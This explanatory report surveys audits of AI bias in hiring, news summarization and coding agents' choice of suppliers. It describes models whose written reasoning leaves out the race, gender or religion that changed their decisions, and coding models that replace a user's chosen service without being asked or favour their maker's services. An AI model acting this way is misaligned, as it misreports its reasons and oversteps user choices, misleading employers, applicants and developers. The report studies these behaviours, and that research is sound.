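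Bias was small in the simple version, where each of the four open-weight models had interview rates for Black and White candidates within about two percentage points of each other. When the prompt described a job at Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "yes" or "no". Across all settings, the largest difference in interview rates was 12 points averaged over the four instructions and 15 points for a single instruction. Clear biases always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

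The gaps stayed about the same for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's text, which had been one possible explanation. They also found gaps in the same direction with text from General Motors and Palantir. The third of the four anti-bias instructions may have contributed, because it told the model to check whether a requirement might unfairly exclude protected groups. The other three did not include this check, and the fourth warned against favouring any race.

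Part of the increase in bias may reflect stricter hiring. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple version and 40% in the realistic one. A slight preference changes few decisions when a model accepts almost everyone, but it can change more when a stricter standard leaves more candidates near the borderline. A test in which nearly every candidate passes is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a competitive search. The stricter standard does not make the bias less important, because employers use screening when they cannot interview everyone.

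When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before each decision, the racial gap in the Meta test disappeared, but it returned when the researchers added the instruction to be selective. For that test, they replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone.

Karvonen and Marks then searched the models' written reasoning for signs of the bias, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found no response that gave race or gender as a reason. They looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4 in a slightly less selective test, where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They found 63 resumes for which its decision changed with the candidate's demographic details, but its reasoning never mentioned those details.

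In one example, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker had the same resume, which described a long career in military information technology. Claude accepted Williams, saying the skills would transfer to the private sector. It rejected Baker, citing an outdated resume format and no experience at a modern technology company. Either explanation would look reasonable to a manager who saw only one.

The audit provides strong evidence for part 2 of the three-part test. It does not test part 1, because Karvonen and Marks told the models not to discriminate but did not ask them whether they would. The models left race out of their explanations, but that does not amount to denying that it matters.

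### Why removing names is not enough

An employer might respond by deleting names before the model sees the resumes. Karvonen and Marks tested this with resumes that contained no names but listed membership of a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly White students and are broadly similar in academic standing. Howard and Georgetown are in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are in Atlanta, so location could not easily explain a difference between the two groups.

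With the Meta description in the prompt, the open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. This does not prove that the models responded to race, because a college also indicates prestige and academic focus. However, an internal correction for race, built from a separate set of names and descriptions, largely removed the difference, which is the best evidence that they did.

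*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a resume without a name still reveals about the candidate. The researchers took 100 resumes written for real job advertisements in Singapore and added details typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women, such as knowing Tamil, volunteering at a mosque or building custom computers. Models asked to guess the candidate's ethnicity and gender were nearly always right. Languages revealed ethnicity. When the researchers left them out too, Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Hobbies, volunteering and activities mostly revealed gender.

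Deleting all of these details would also remove information that an employer may legitimately want. A second language is useful in some jobs, and a robotics club may indicate technical interest. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated about 61,000 resumes from US population statistics, so that education and experience vary between groups roughly as they do in real life. They then estimated how much of each gap in scores between groups came from qualifications and how much from names and addresses.

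In 49 of 80 tests that did not explicitly mention gender or race, the applicant's group also had a direct effect on the score that neither route explained. That effect must come from something in the resume. One likely reason the analysis did not trace it is that it sorts detailed information into broad categories, which loses some of what the details reveal about a person. In 6 of 120 tests, the direct effect and the effect through resume details ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. An auditor who compared only the average scores would have concluded that those models were fair.

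### Finding factors that the reasoning leaves out

A paired test can detect only the factors that an auditor thinks to vary. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. Their target is unverbalized bias, a factor that changes a model's decisions but that its written reasoning does not give as a reason. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might influence a decision, such as gender, language skills or writing style. It does not see any of the tested model's answers.
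2. For each factor, a model writes two versions of an application, one with the factor added or strengthened and one with it removed. Another model checks whether the versions differ in other ways, a filter that rejected 42% of the proposed factors.
3. The tested model reasons about each version and makes a decision. The researchers apply McNemar's test to the discordant pairs, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of factors. They start with a small sample and add applications only for factors that still look promising.
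4. A language model reads the reasoning in the discordant pairs. If it finds the factor given as a reason in more than 30% of cases, the pipeline discards it, because the model has been open enough about it.

The 30% threshold tolerates mistakes by the model that reads the reasoning, but it also lets a bias count as unverbalized when the tested model's reasoning cites it in a quarter of the relevant cases. Arcuschin and colleagues found that most factors fell well above or well below the threshold, so moving it somewhat made little difference. They also checked the pipeline on a model they had instructed to be biased. The pipeline found 85% of the biases the model was told to hide, always got their direction right, and never flagged one that the model stated openly.

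The hiring test used seven models and the resume data of Karvonen and Marks. Five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. QwQ-32B also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, which the job did not require, by 4 points. The effects were smaller than in the earlier audit, probably because these models always reasoned before deciding. Both studies used the same resumes, so they are not fully independent.

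In the clearest example, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed in the applicant's religion. Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 93 approvals. In one pair, a single sentence about the applicant's religion reversed the decision. Claude called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one version and said good credit outweighed it in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

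Individual results from the pipeline are less certain than the overall pattern. Only 67% of the detected biases had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. But across hiring, loans and university admissions, every gender effect favoured women and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. That consistency would be very unlikely if most of the findings were noise.

A model with few unverbalized biases is not necessarily fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest in this study. The pipeline flagged 30 factors in the other six models, but only three of these in Grok. Of the other 27, 17 had no statistically significant effect in Grok, and its reasoning mentioned the remaining 10. Grok's responses discussed race and gender far more often than the other models' did. For one factor related to race, 67.5% of its ordinary responses raised the subject, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's.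 In admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background as a contribution to diversity, while in loans it tended to mention the background and call it irrelevant. The pipeline treats both as openness, although calling the background irrelevant could be a false claim of neutrality if it still changes the decision.

The pipeline therefore gives good evidence for part 2 and for something close to part 1. It shows that a model's explanation is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the model would deny the influence if asked.

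### Applications written by AI

Models also respond to who wrote the application. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 resumes from before the spread of AI writing tools and had several models rewrite the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original. After the researchers controlled for writing quality, most models still strongly preferred their own version, with a bias of 67% to 82%. The bias is the chance that a model chooses its own summary minus the chance that it chooses the original, so at 82% a model would choose its own about 91 times in 100.

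In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. That probably overstates the advantage in practice, because the models saw only the summaries when they compared candidates. The models are also old, such as GPT-4o.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and showed them more of the application. Eleven models wrote cover letters for the same candidates, and nine of them scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters averaged 0.45 points above the evaluator's usual score for that candidate, and Llama 3.1 8B's averaged 0.53 below. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. Some models also favoured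 their own letters, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own.

Even the smaller differences could change a shortlist. In the worst combination, stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their place because of the writing tool, on top of about 2 who would have lost it through ordinary variation in scores. Most of the preference came from measurable features of the writing, above all how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. The models may therefore have responded to the style rather than recognized its author. Neither study asked the models whether they favour AI-written applications, so both address part 2 only.

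### The direction of the tilt

Most of these audits establish only part 2 of the three-part test, so their results are evidence of bias but not yet of leakage.

Part 3 is especially important because the direction of the tilt differs between studies. In the older study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. In most of the audits of newer models, the tilt in US hiring goes against the traditional stereotype, so an auditor who assumed that models prefer the group it favours would predict the wrong result. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal, but they did not test this. They also found that models which favoured Black-coded names tended to favour women. This may indicate a common cause, but it does not identify a preference.

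These findings do not settle the claims against Workday, because the researchers tested general-purpose models with their own prompts, not the company's product.

### Audits that disagree

Several other studies support the finding on gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which examines hiring in Japan, cites an evaluation by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. It also notes a contrasting result and suggests that which gender a model favours may depend on how the researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description.

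*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose between two equally qualified candidates. When the models had to pick one, they chose White men least often, although GPT-5 was almost balanced. The pattern was weaker or reversed for a sales job that required German. The researchers also let the models decline to choose, which is the right answer when two candidates are equal. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 99% of cases and GPT-5 in 98%, but Gemma 3 12B declined in only 37%. A preference that appears when a prompt forces a choice may therefore rarely affect an employer who allows ties. Like the other audits, this one addresses part 2.

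The results for race are less consistent. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) summarizes a large experiment by An and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to female names but lower scores to names associated with Black men. The gender result fits the pattern above, while the result for Black men contradicts it.

In Singapore, Tan and colleagues found an ordering that looks much more like traditional discrimination. Across 18 models, resumes with details typical of Chinese men usually did best, followed by other Chinese and Caucasian groups. Indian and Malay candidates did worst, and women from these two groups ranked lowest when the models scored each resume separately. When models compared two resumes without giving reasons, the gap between the best and worst groups was modest, at about 6.5 percentage points. Asking for reasons raised the average gap to 7.2 points, but the effect varied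 between models and was not statistically significant.

Some of Tan's markers could be relevant to a job. For example, a robotics club, which the researchers assigned to men, might reasonably help a candidate for a technical post. But the ordering was similar in male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. In a further test, where the resumes differed only in the languages listed, all four models chose the Chinese-associated version most often. Since the 18 models come largely from the same developers as those in the US audits, differences in the groups and cues probably explain more of the disagreement than differences in the models. The study gives evidence for part 2, but in the opposite direction from what the US results would suggest about minorities.

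At least one audit found no reliable bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested decisions about jobs, loans and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from picking out striking comparisons afterward. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Whether the model rated or ranked the applications had effects about as large as the demographic differences. Part 2 therefore does not hold for the names and formats they used.

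The same paper on pain management describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. They found that two cues for the same group, such as a name and another personal detail, often changed a model's answers in different ways, so the choice of cue affected both the size and the direction of the measured bias. A company testing its own screening system for bias should therefore use several cues for each group.

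## Testing what summaries keep and leave out

Bias is harder to measure in a summary than in a resume screen, which ends in a yes or no that an auditor can count. A model can favor one side in a summary without writing a false sentence or stating an opinion. It can keep more of that side's facts, put them first, or quote that side's speakers and only paraphrase the other's. It can also use tone, introducing equally good evidence with "experts found" for one side and "critics claim" for the other. Someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice.

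Checking each sentence of a summary for accuracy does not catch omissions, because a missing argument leaves no sentence to check. Omissions are common. *ARC* (2025) counted the arguments that survived in summaries of long documents, and every model tested left some out. Standard similarity scores can also mislead. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) scored several summaries of a toy debate between three speakers. A summary that left out one speaker scored 0.71, while a fair paraphrase of all three scored only 0.62.

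### Counting the points that survive

A better test counts points:

1. Collect texts on a topic that together contain equally many points for each side, and shuffle their order for every run.
2. Before the model sees them, list every point and label the side it supports.
3. Ask for a summary in ordinary words, without mentioning balance.
4. Mark which points survive, and compare each side's share of them with its share of the input.

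Here is an invented example. A model summarizes articles about closing a high street to cars. Supporters say that a similar scheme nearby cut traffic injuries by a third, that the air would be cleaner, that cafes could put tables outside, and that 58% of residents are in favour. Opponents say that deliveries would be harder, that disabled visitors would have to park farther away, that buses would take eight minutes longer, and that shops could lose customers. The model writes:

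> The council is considering closing the high street to cars. A similar scheme nearby cut traffic injuries by a third, and 58% of residents are in favour. Supporters also expect cleaner air. Some opponents worry that shops could lose customers.

Every sentence in the summary is accurate, but it keeps three of the four supporting points and only one of the four opposing points, so the supporters' share rises from 50% to 75%. The supporting points also come first and contain all the figures. Any short summary has to leave something out, so an auditor needs to check many of them before concluding that the model's summaries are slanted.

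*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to two debates in the European Parliament. It scored each proposal from 0 to 1 according to the arguments for and against it, with 0.5 meaning an even balance. A proposal to continue a programme of regulatory reform scored 0.47 in the original debate, 0.54 in Claude Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Claude Haiku's. Haiku's summary contained three points in favour and one against.

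The labels behind these scores are open to question, because Claude Haiku also did the labelling and one of the three points it counted in favour was mainly about investing in education, research and innovation. People find the task hard too, and in a separate test expert coders agreed on about 77% of the argument pairs.

### Merging news from several sources

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested how 13 open-weight models summarize news. They grouped 742 articles into 181 events, each covered by outlets that AllSides, a company that rates political bias in news, had labelled left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. In one test, they gave the models an equal number of articles from each group, in random order, with a plain request for a comprehensive summary. A classifier trained on labelled news articles then estimated the summary's political leaning. Equal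 representation would give each group about 33%.

| Model | Left (%) | Centre (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.1 | 6.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.3 | 4.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0 | 8.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.6 | 5.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.6 | 22.3 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 30.7 | 19.9 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 3B | 37.4 | 6.2 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2 | 6.8 | 54.0 |
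| Llama 3 70B | 38.2 | 5.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.4 | 21.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.3 | 7.2 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.8 | 18.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1 | 9.3 | 65.6 |

The share of centrist content was well below a third in every model. All the Llama models leaned right, as did all the Gemma models except the smallest. Huang and colleagues describe Qwen as the family with the strongest left-leaning tendency. It did lean further left than the other two families, but only the smallest Qwen model produced clearly more left-leaning than right-leaning content. The next three were close to even, and the largest leaned right.

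The apparent shortage of centrist content may come from how it was measured. The 33% target is based on the outlets' labels, while the results are based on a classifier's ratings of the text. A centrist article may quote a Democrat and then a Republican, and the classifier could count the first passage as left and the second as right. If the classifier rarely rates text as centrist, even a summary that kept everything would appear to lack centrist content. Running the classifier on the source articles would provide the right baseline. The differences between the families are more reliable, because the same classifier rated summaries of the same events.

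Huang and colleagues also tried four prompts that asked for fairer summaries. Step-by-step guidelines improved fairness most consistently. But with these prompts, the summaries from all three families mentioned fewer of the people, places and organizations in the sources.

### Summarizing one article at a time

A July 2026 audit of AI browsers, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. It used the built-in summary functions of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet to summarize 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then rated the articles and summaries on a scale from very left to very right. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, and about 95% of neutral articles received a neutral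 one.

These rates make the overall change look larger than it was. Most of the articles were neutral to begin with, so even a low rate of added slant affects many summaries. The full counts, converted here to percentages, show the net effect:

| Text | Left (%) | Neutral (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 21.2 | 60.8 | 18.0 |
| Edge summaries | 15.8 | 74.8 | 9.4 |
| Chrome summaries | 16.7 | 67.9 | 15.5 |
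| Comet summaries | 19.4 | 62.7 | 17.9 |

Comet barely changed the overall distribution of slant. Edge reduced slant the most, cutting the share of right-leaning texts by almost half and the share of left-leaning texts by about a quarter. As a result, 63% of Edge's slanted summaries leaned left, compared with 54% of the slanted original articles.

All three browsers also toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. On average, 41% of pro-Republican articles received a more neutral summary, compared with 23% of anti-Republican ones. For Democrats, the two rates were almost equal. Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and suggest that praise often lies in the framing, which a summary easily loses, while criticism is often the substance of the story. Criticism of Democrats was also more often a side issue, which is easier to cut. This explanation is plausible, but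 20 articles are too few to rule out political bias.

The sample also leaves out Breitbart, a right-leaning outlet, and ZeroHedge. Xia and colleagues had planned to include both but dropped them because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages. Comet's reply gave the user's or organization's settings as the reason, although the articles were accessible. The cause may be technical or commercial. The figures for slant do not reflect the fact that readers of those two sites got no summary.

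### Why both results can be true

The browser audit mainly measures how the tone of a single article changes. A browser that summarizes one right-leaning article can replace "reckless scheme" with "plan", but it has no left-leaning article from which to add the other side's case. A model that merges several articles has to select among them, so it can write in a mild tone and still take most of its points from one side. The same model could therefore reduce slant when it summarizes one article and create an imbalance when it merges several.

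The two studies also used different judges. GPT-5.2 rated 61% of the original articles as neutral, although only a third of the outlets were centrist. The classifier used by Huang and colleagues rated at most 22% of any model's output as centrist. Part of the disagreement may come from the judges having different thresholds for rating a text as neutral or centrist. The systems also differ, since the browsers run commercial models and Huang and colleagues tested older open-weight ones.

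### Who gets left out of parliamentary summaries

The 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues measures selection more directly, because it follows individual speakers. Five models summarized 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. A separate model read only the summary and extracted what it could find about each speaker's issues, positions, arguments and proposals. The researchers compared these extractions with the original speeches. This let them separate inclusion bias, where a summary leaves out what some groups said, from hallucination bias, where it attributes things to them that they did not say. Three experts checked a sample of the extractions and found 96% accurate.

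When the models summarized a whole debate in one step, most of them covered speakers unevenly depending on when they spoke. The Claude models covered early speakers best, while Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured the last speakers and ignored many in the middle. After adjusting for speaking order, the researchers found that the Claude models' summaries included more of what left-of-centre parties had said. This difference came mainly from what the summaries included rather than from misrepresentation.

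They tested two corrections. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly reduce the bias related to speaking order. Summarizing each speech separately under fixed headings, such as position and argument, and then merging the results made the coverage of early, middle and late speakers more even in all five models, but the differences between parties remained. In Phi-4, the advantage of left-of-centre parties became measurable only after this second correction, because its earlier summaries had left out too many speakers for a comparison. Finding no party bias in a model that leaves out many speakers therefore does not show that the model is fair.

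The party analysis adjusts for when people spoke but not for the length or language of their speeches. The study also found that speakers of less common languages were represented less faithfully. If parties differ in speech length or language, those differences may explain some of the apparent party bias.

### The trouble with judging slant

Most of these results depend on a model's judgement of political slant, which is not very reliable. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models labelled the slant of 12,000 news articles. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the AllSides label 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The closed models all tended to overuse "centre". Part of the mismatch comes from the labels, which often reflect an outlet's reputation, even though a left-leaning newspaper also publishes plain reports.

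The same study shows how a judge model can make results harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro recognized 89% of the summaries that GPT-5 had deliberately slanted to the left, but only about 60% of those slanted to the right. The experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations: GPT-5 may write weaker right-leaning summaries, or Gemini may be worse at recognizing them.

A judge may also react to the outlet's name instead of the text. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, gave six models the same articles under different outlet names. The models' ratings moved towards the outlet's reputation, and even invented names that sounded political had an effect. In summaries, naming an outlet changed the share of people and organizations presented negatively by an average of 12 to 16 percentage points, though some of that is probably ordinary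 variation between runs. Auditors should remove outlet names before rating a text, and use the same judge for the sources and the summaries.

Human ratings are a useful but imperfect check. In the browser audit, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator on 80% of a small sample, and two human annotators agreed with each other on 79%.

Even with a perfect judge, an auditor has to choose a definition of a neutral summary before looking at the results, because researchers use several. Huang and colleagues measure whether a summary gives each side equal space and whether it gives each side space in proportion to the sources. When five of six articles come from one side, a summary cannot do both. They also favor a neutral tone, whereas Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, try to preserve the moral framing of the original article. Xia and colleagues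 point out that emotional language can convey how urgent or important an event is.

These choices may explain why studies disagree about which way models lean politically. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (2025) used 20,344 articles on five disputed issues, including abortion and gun control, and found a consistent pro-Democratic bias in several well-known models. But most of the models Huang and colleagues tested leaned right.

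### The missing experiment

None of these studies of summaries also asked the same models which party or side they favour. They provide evidence of varying strength for part 2 of the three-part test but none for part 1 or part 3, so leakage in summaries remains unproven.

The closest attempt is *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025). Four models summarized centrist reports on 1,018 political events, and the researchers measured whether each summary was more similar to left-leaning or right-leaning coverage of the same event. Gemini's summaries were the closest to right-leaning coverage and GPT's the closest to left-leaning coverage, but the differences were tiny. The models also labelled the stance of news articles, voted as United Nations delegates and answered questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers used the survey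 answers to compare the models with men and women, not with political parties. They infer political leanings from labelling mistakes, but a model that mislabels left-leaning articles may simply be bad at recognizing them.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) combines a political questionnaire with practical tasks, but the tasks involve classification, not summarization. It also tests the effect of giving the model a political persona in the prompt, so it provides little evidence about the model's default preferences.

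The missing experiment would first measure the model's stated and revealed preferences between the parties, using the direct questions and repeated choices described earlier. In a separate session, the model would then summarize two versions of each debate. In one version, for example, a Democrat argues for a new bus route and a Republican argues against it, and in the other they swap speeches. Everything else stays the same, so if party labels don't affect the summaries, they should keep the two parties' points equally often over both versions combined. This test doesn't require a definition of a neutral summary or a judge to rate the slant.

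The debates should be about local questions on which the parties have no fixed position, because a politician who argues against the party line might confuse the model. The auditor should also have the model summarize each version several times to measure how much its summaries normally vary.

A model would meet all three parts of the test if it said it had no preference, picked Democrats in most of the forced choices, and kept more points when a Democrat made them. But a model might treat the parties equally and still favour one side of a policy debate, such as support for stricter gun laws. Testing that is harder because the two sides' arguments cannot be identical, so people would first have to rate them as equally strong.

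## Testing choices of code, tools and work

Selection is easier to measure in code than in summaries, because code has to specify which services it uses. Suppose a programmer asks a model to "add a message queue", which lets one part of a program leave messages for another part to pick up later. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM all sell message queues, and the programmer hasn't chosen one. Unless the model builds a simple queue itself, it has to load one company's software, use its commands and leave a place for the password to its service.

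### Why users seldom notice the choice

A coding agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent open-ended requests in real projects, without naming any tool, and recorded 2,430 choices. When a developer says "add a database", the agent installs the software, sets up the connection and saves the result in the project, and the developer may never see a list of alternatives. The agent's most common choice overall was to write its own code instead of picking a supplier, which it did in 12 of the 20 categories tested.

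A user who reviews the code will mostly check whether it works, and code for any of the suppliers could work. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people with experience in software or AI replies in which a model had switched the service in the user's code to another company's. Participants rated the reply acceptable in 87% of votes. The researchers conclude that people had failed to notice the change, but some may have noticed it and not minded. When the researchers pointed out such a change in the second part of the study, 66% of participants called it unnecessary and 60% said it undermined their right to choose.

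### Models that favour their makers' services

Several companies that develop language models also sell services that programs use. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own company's services. The researchers compared ten models with ties to a supplier with three controls, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, that have no known ties to any supplier in the test. The suppliers were Google, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba, plus Microsoft and OpenAI, which the researchers counted as one supplier because of their partnership.

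The test covers 20 scenarios, such as storing files, translating text and sending messages, in which several suppliers offer comparable services. Each scenario has four small tasks, 80 in all, and each task has three prompts. One describes the task in plain words, one gives a program with gaps, and one lists suitable services from different suppliers. The plain prompt requires "one concrete third-party managed service or hosted API", so the model cannot avoid the choice by writing its own service. With five outputs per prompt, the 13 models produced 13 × 80 × 3 × 5 = 15,600 programs.

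For each scenario, the researchers calculated how much more often a model used its own supplier than the controls did:

excess preference = share of the model's outputs using its own supplier − share of the controls' outputs using that supplier

A program that uses two suppliers counts half for each. The final score averages the scenarios, weighted by the number of outputs.

In a hypothetical example, a Google model uses Google's service in 60% of its message-queue programs and the controls use it in 45% of theirs, an excess of 15 points. For file storage, the model uses Google's service in 20% of programs and the controls in 25%, an excess of −5 points. If both scenarios have the same number of outputs, the score is +5.

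An even split between five suppliers would give each 20%. Compared with that, the model's 60% would look like a bias of 40 points, but the controls would also appear to have a bias of 25 points towards a company they have no tie to. Google's service may simply be popular, well documented or a good fit for the task. An even split can also make a model appear to avoid its maker when it uses its maker's services more than the controls do. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small used IBM's services in only 3.2% of its direct outputs, but the controls used them in about 0.2% of theirs.

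A drawback of comparing with controls is that it cancels out any bias that all models share. If every model overused Google, the score would measure only how much more Google's models did so than the rest.

To test agent work, ten of the models each built small projects of ten files, in 2,000 runs altogether. In each project, four files matched the direct tasks, two were helpers, and four later files had other functions. In the message-queue project, for example, the later files summarized results, checked messages for unsafe content, translated them and stored records. The table gives the excess preference in percentage points. An asterisk marks results that do not differ significantly from zero. For runs whose first file used the model's own supplier, the last column gives that supplier's share in the later files.

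| Model | Own supplier | Direct coding | Agent work | Share in later files (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | +0.5* | +6.9 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 | 79.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 | 66.1 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested | not tested |
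| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 | 14.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0* | +3.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested | not tested |

In direct coding, six of the ten models used their own supplier significantly more than the controls did, but two used it significantly less. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite chose Amazon in 11.8% of its outputs, compared with about 26% for the controls, and chose Google in 44.7%. Google's two Gemini models also differed from each other. A model's tie to a supplier therefore does not predict whether it will favor that supplier in direct coding.

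Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the excess. In direct coding, it lowered the excess for Gemini 2.5 Flash from +30.9 points to −3.5, which is not significant. For Nova Pro, it raised the excess from +4.9 to +16.8. In agent work, the excess for Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about +39 with or without the list.

### Stronger effects in agent work

Catal and colleagues tested seven supplier-linked models as agents. All seven favoured their own supplier, and this preference grew significantly in six of them. When the researchers repeated the test with different agent software, the large effects remained, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at +37.2 points and Nova Pro at +22.9, but the effects for the IBM and Alibaba models fell to about zero. The evidence is therefore good for the Google, Amazon and OpenAI models and weak for the other two.

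The order of the list strongly affected agents' choices. Four models chose their own supplier in 67.3% of cases when it came first and in 30.2% when it came last. Catal and colleagues randomized the order in the main test, so order effects do not explain their results. But whoever writes the list can influence the outcome about as much as the strongest bias in the study did.

The share in later files is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file in 149 of 197 runs, and in those runs Google's share in the later files was 90.3%. Catal and colleagues describe this as a possible path to lock-in, where a project comes to depend on one company. But they do not compare these runs with runs that began with another supplier. A model that used Google for nearly everything would get a high figure even if its first choice had no effect on the later ones. Using one supplier also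 means one account and one bill, which many developers would want. A better test would supply a prewritten first file that uses Google's service in half the runs and Amazon's in the other half, then measure how the later files differ. The figure for Qwen 3.6 Plus comes from only nine runs.

The study gives good evidence for part 2 of the three-part test in several models. It does not address part 1, because the researchers did not ask the models whether they favour their makers' services. It does not address part 3 either. Catal and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence of intent.

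### Replacing a service the user had chosen

The study by Zhang and colleagues began with a case in which the user had already chosen a tool. One of the researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a speech recognition program that used Dragonfly, an open-source tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. GPT-3.5 fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

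To find out how common this is, the researchers built 17,014 prompts about 30 kinds of programs and gave them to seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the prompts contained working or faulty code that already used a particular service. In these, the researchers asked the model to debug the code, translate it into another programming language, add tests or a new function, or remove unused lines, but never to switch to a different service.

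The models replaced the service in 11,582 of about 571,000 replies, or 2.0%. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek V2.5 and Llama 3.1 405B to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Debugging and translation, which often involve rewriting large parts of a program, led to the most replacements. When the models only had to add tests or a function, the rate was about 0.3%. A replacement is unlikely in any single request, but a developer who makes hundreds of requests would probably encounter several.

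The models removed Microsoft's services most often and substituted Google's most often, but Google's made up only 14.9% of the replacements. The replacements also did not significantly match the suppliers that the models chose when they wrote programs from scratch. If a stable preference caused the replacements, the two should match. Many of these cases may therefore be careless rewriting, which is still a problem for the user but is weaker evidence of a preference than the Google example suggests.

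When the models wrote new programs, they relied mostly on a few suppliers. For speech recognition, DeepSeek V2.5 used Google in 98.6% of its replies. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' cloud hosting choices with market share. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and appeared in more than 30% of the programs, while Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the market but appeared in only 2%.

This mismatch shows that the models do not simply copy the market, but market share is an imperfect standard. Large companies account for much of the spending on cloud services, and the services that suit them may not suit a short Python program. The prompts also used the phrase "open-source services", which is an odd way to request commercial hosting. The mismatch could also reflect how often each supplier appears in the training data. The 2% figure may not apply to newer models. In the tests by Catal and colleagues,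 the controls used Microsoft or OpenAI services in about 27% of their direct outputs, although the tasks were different.

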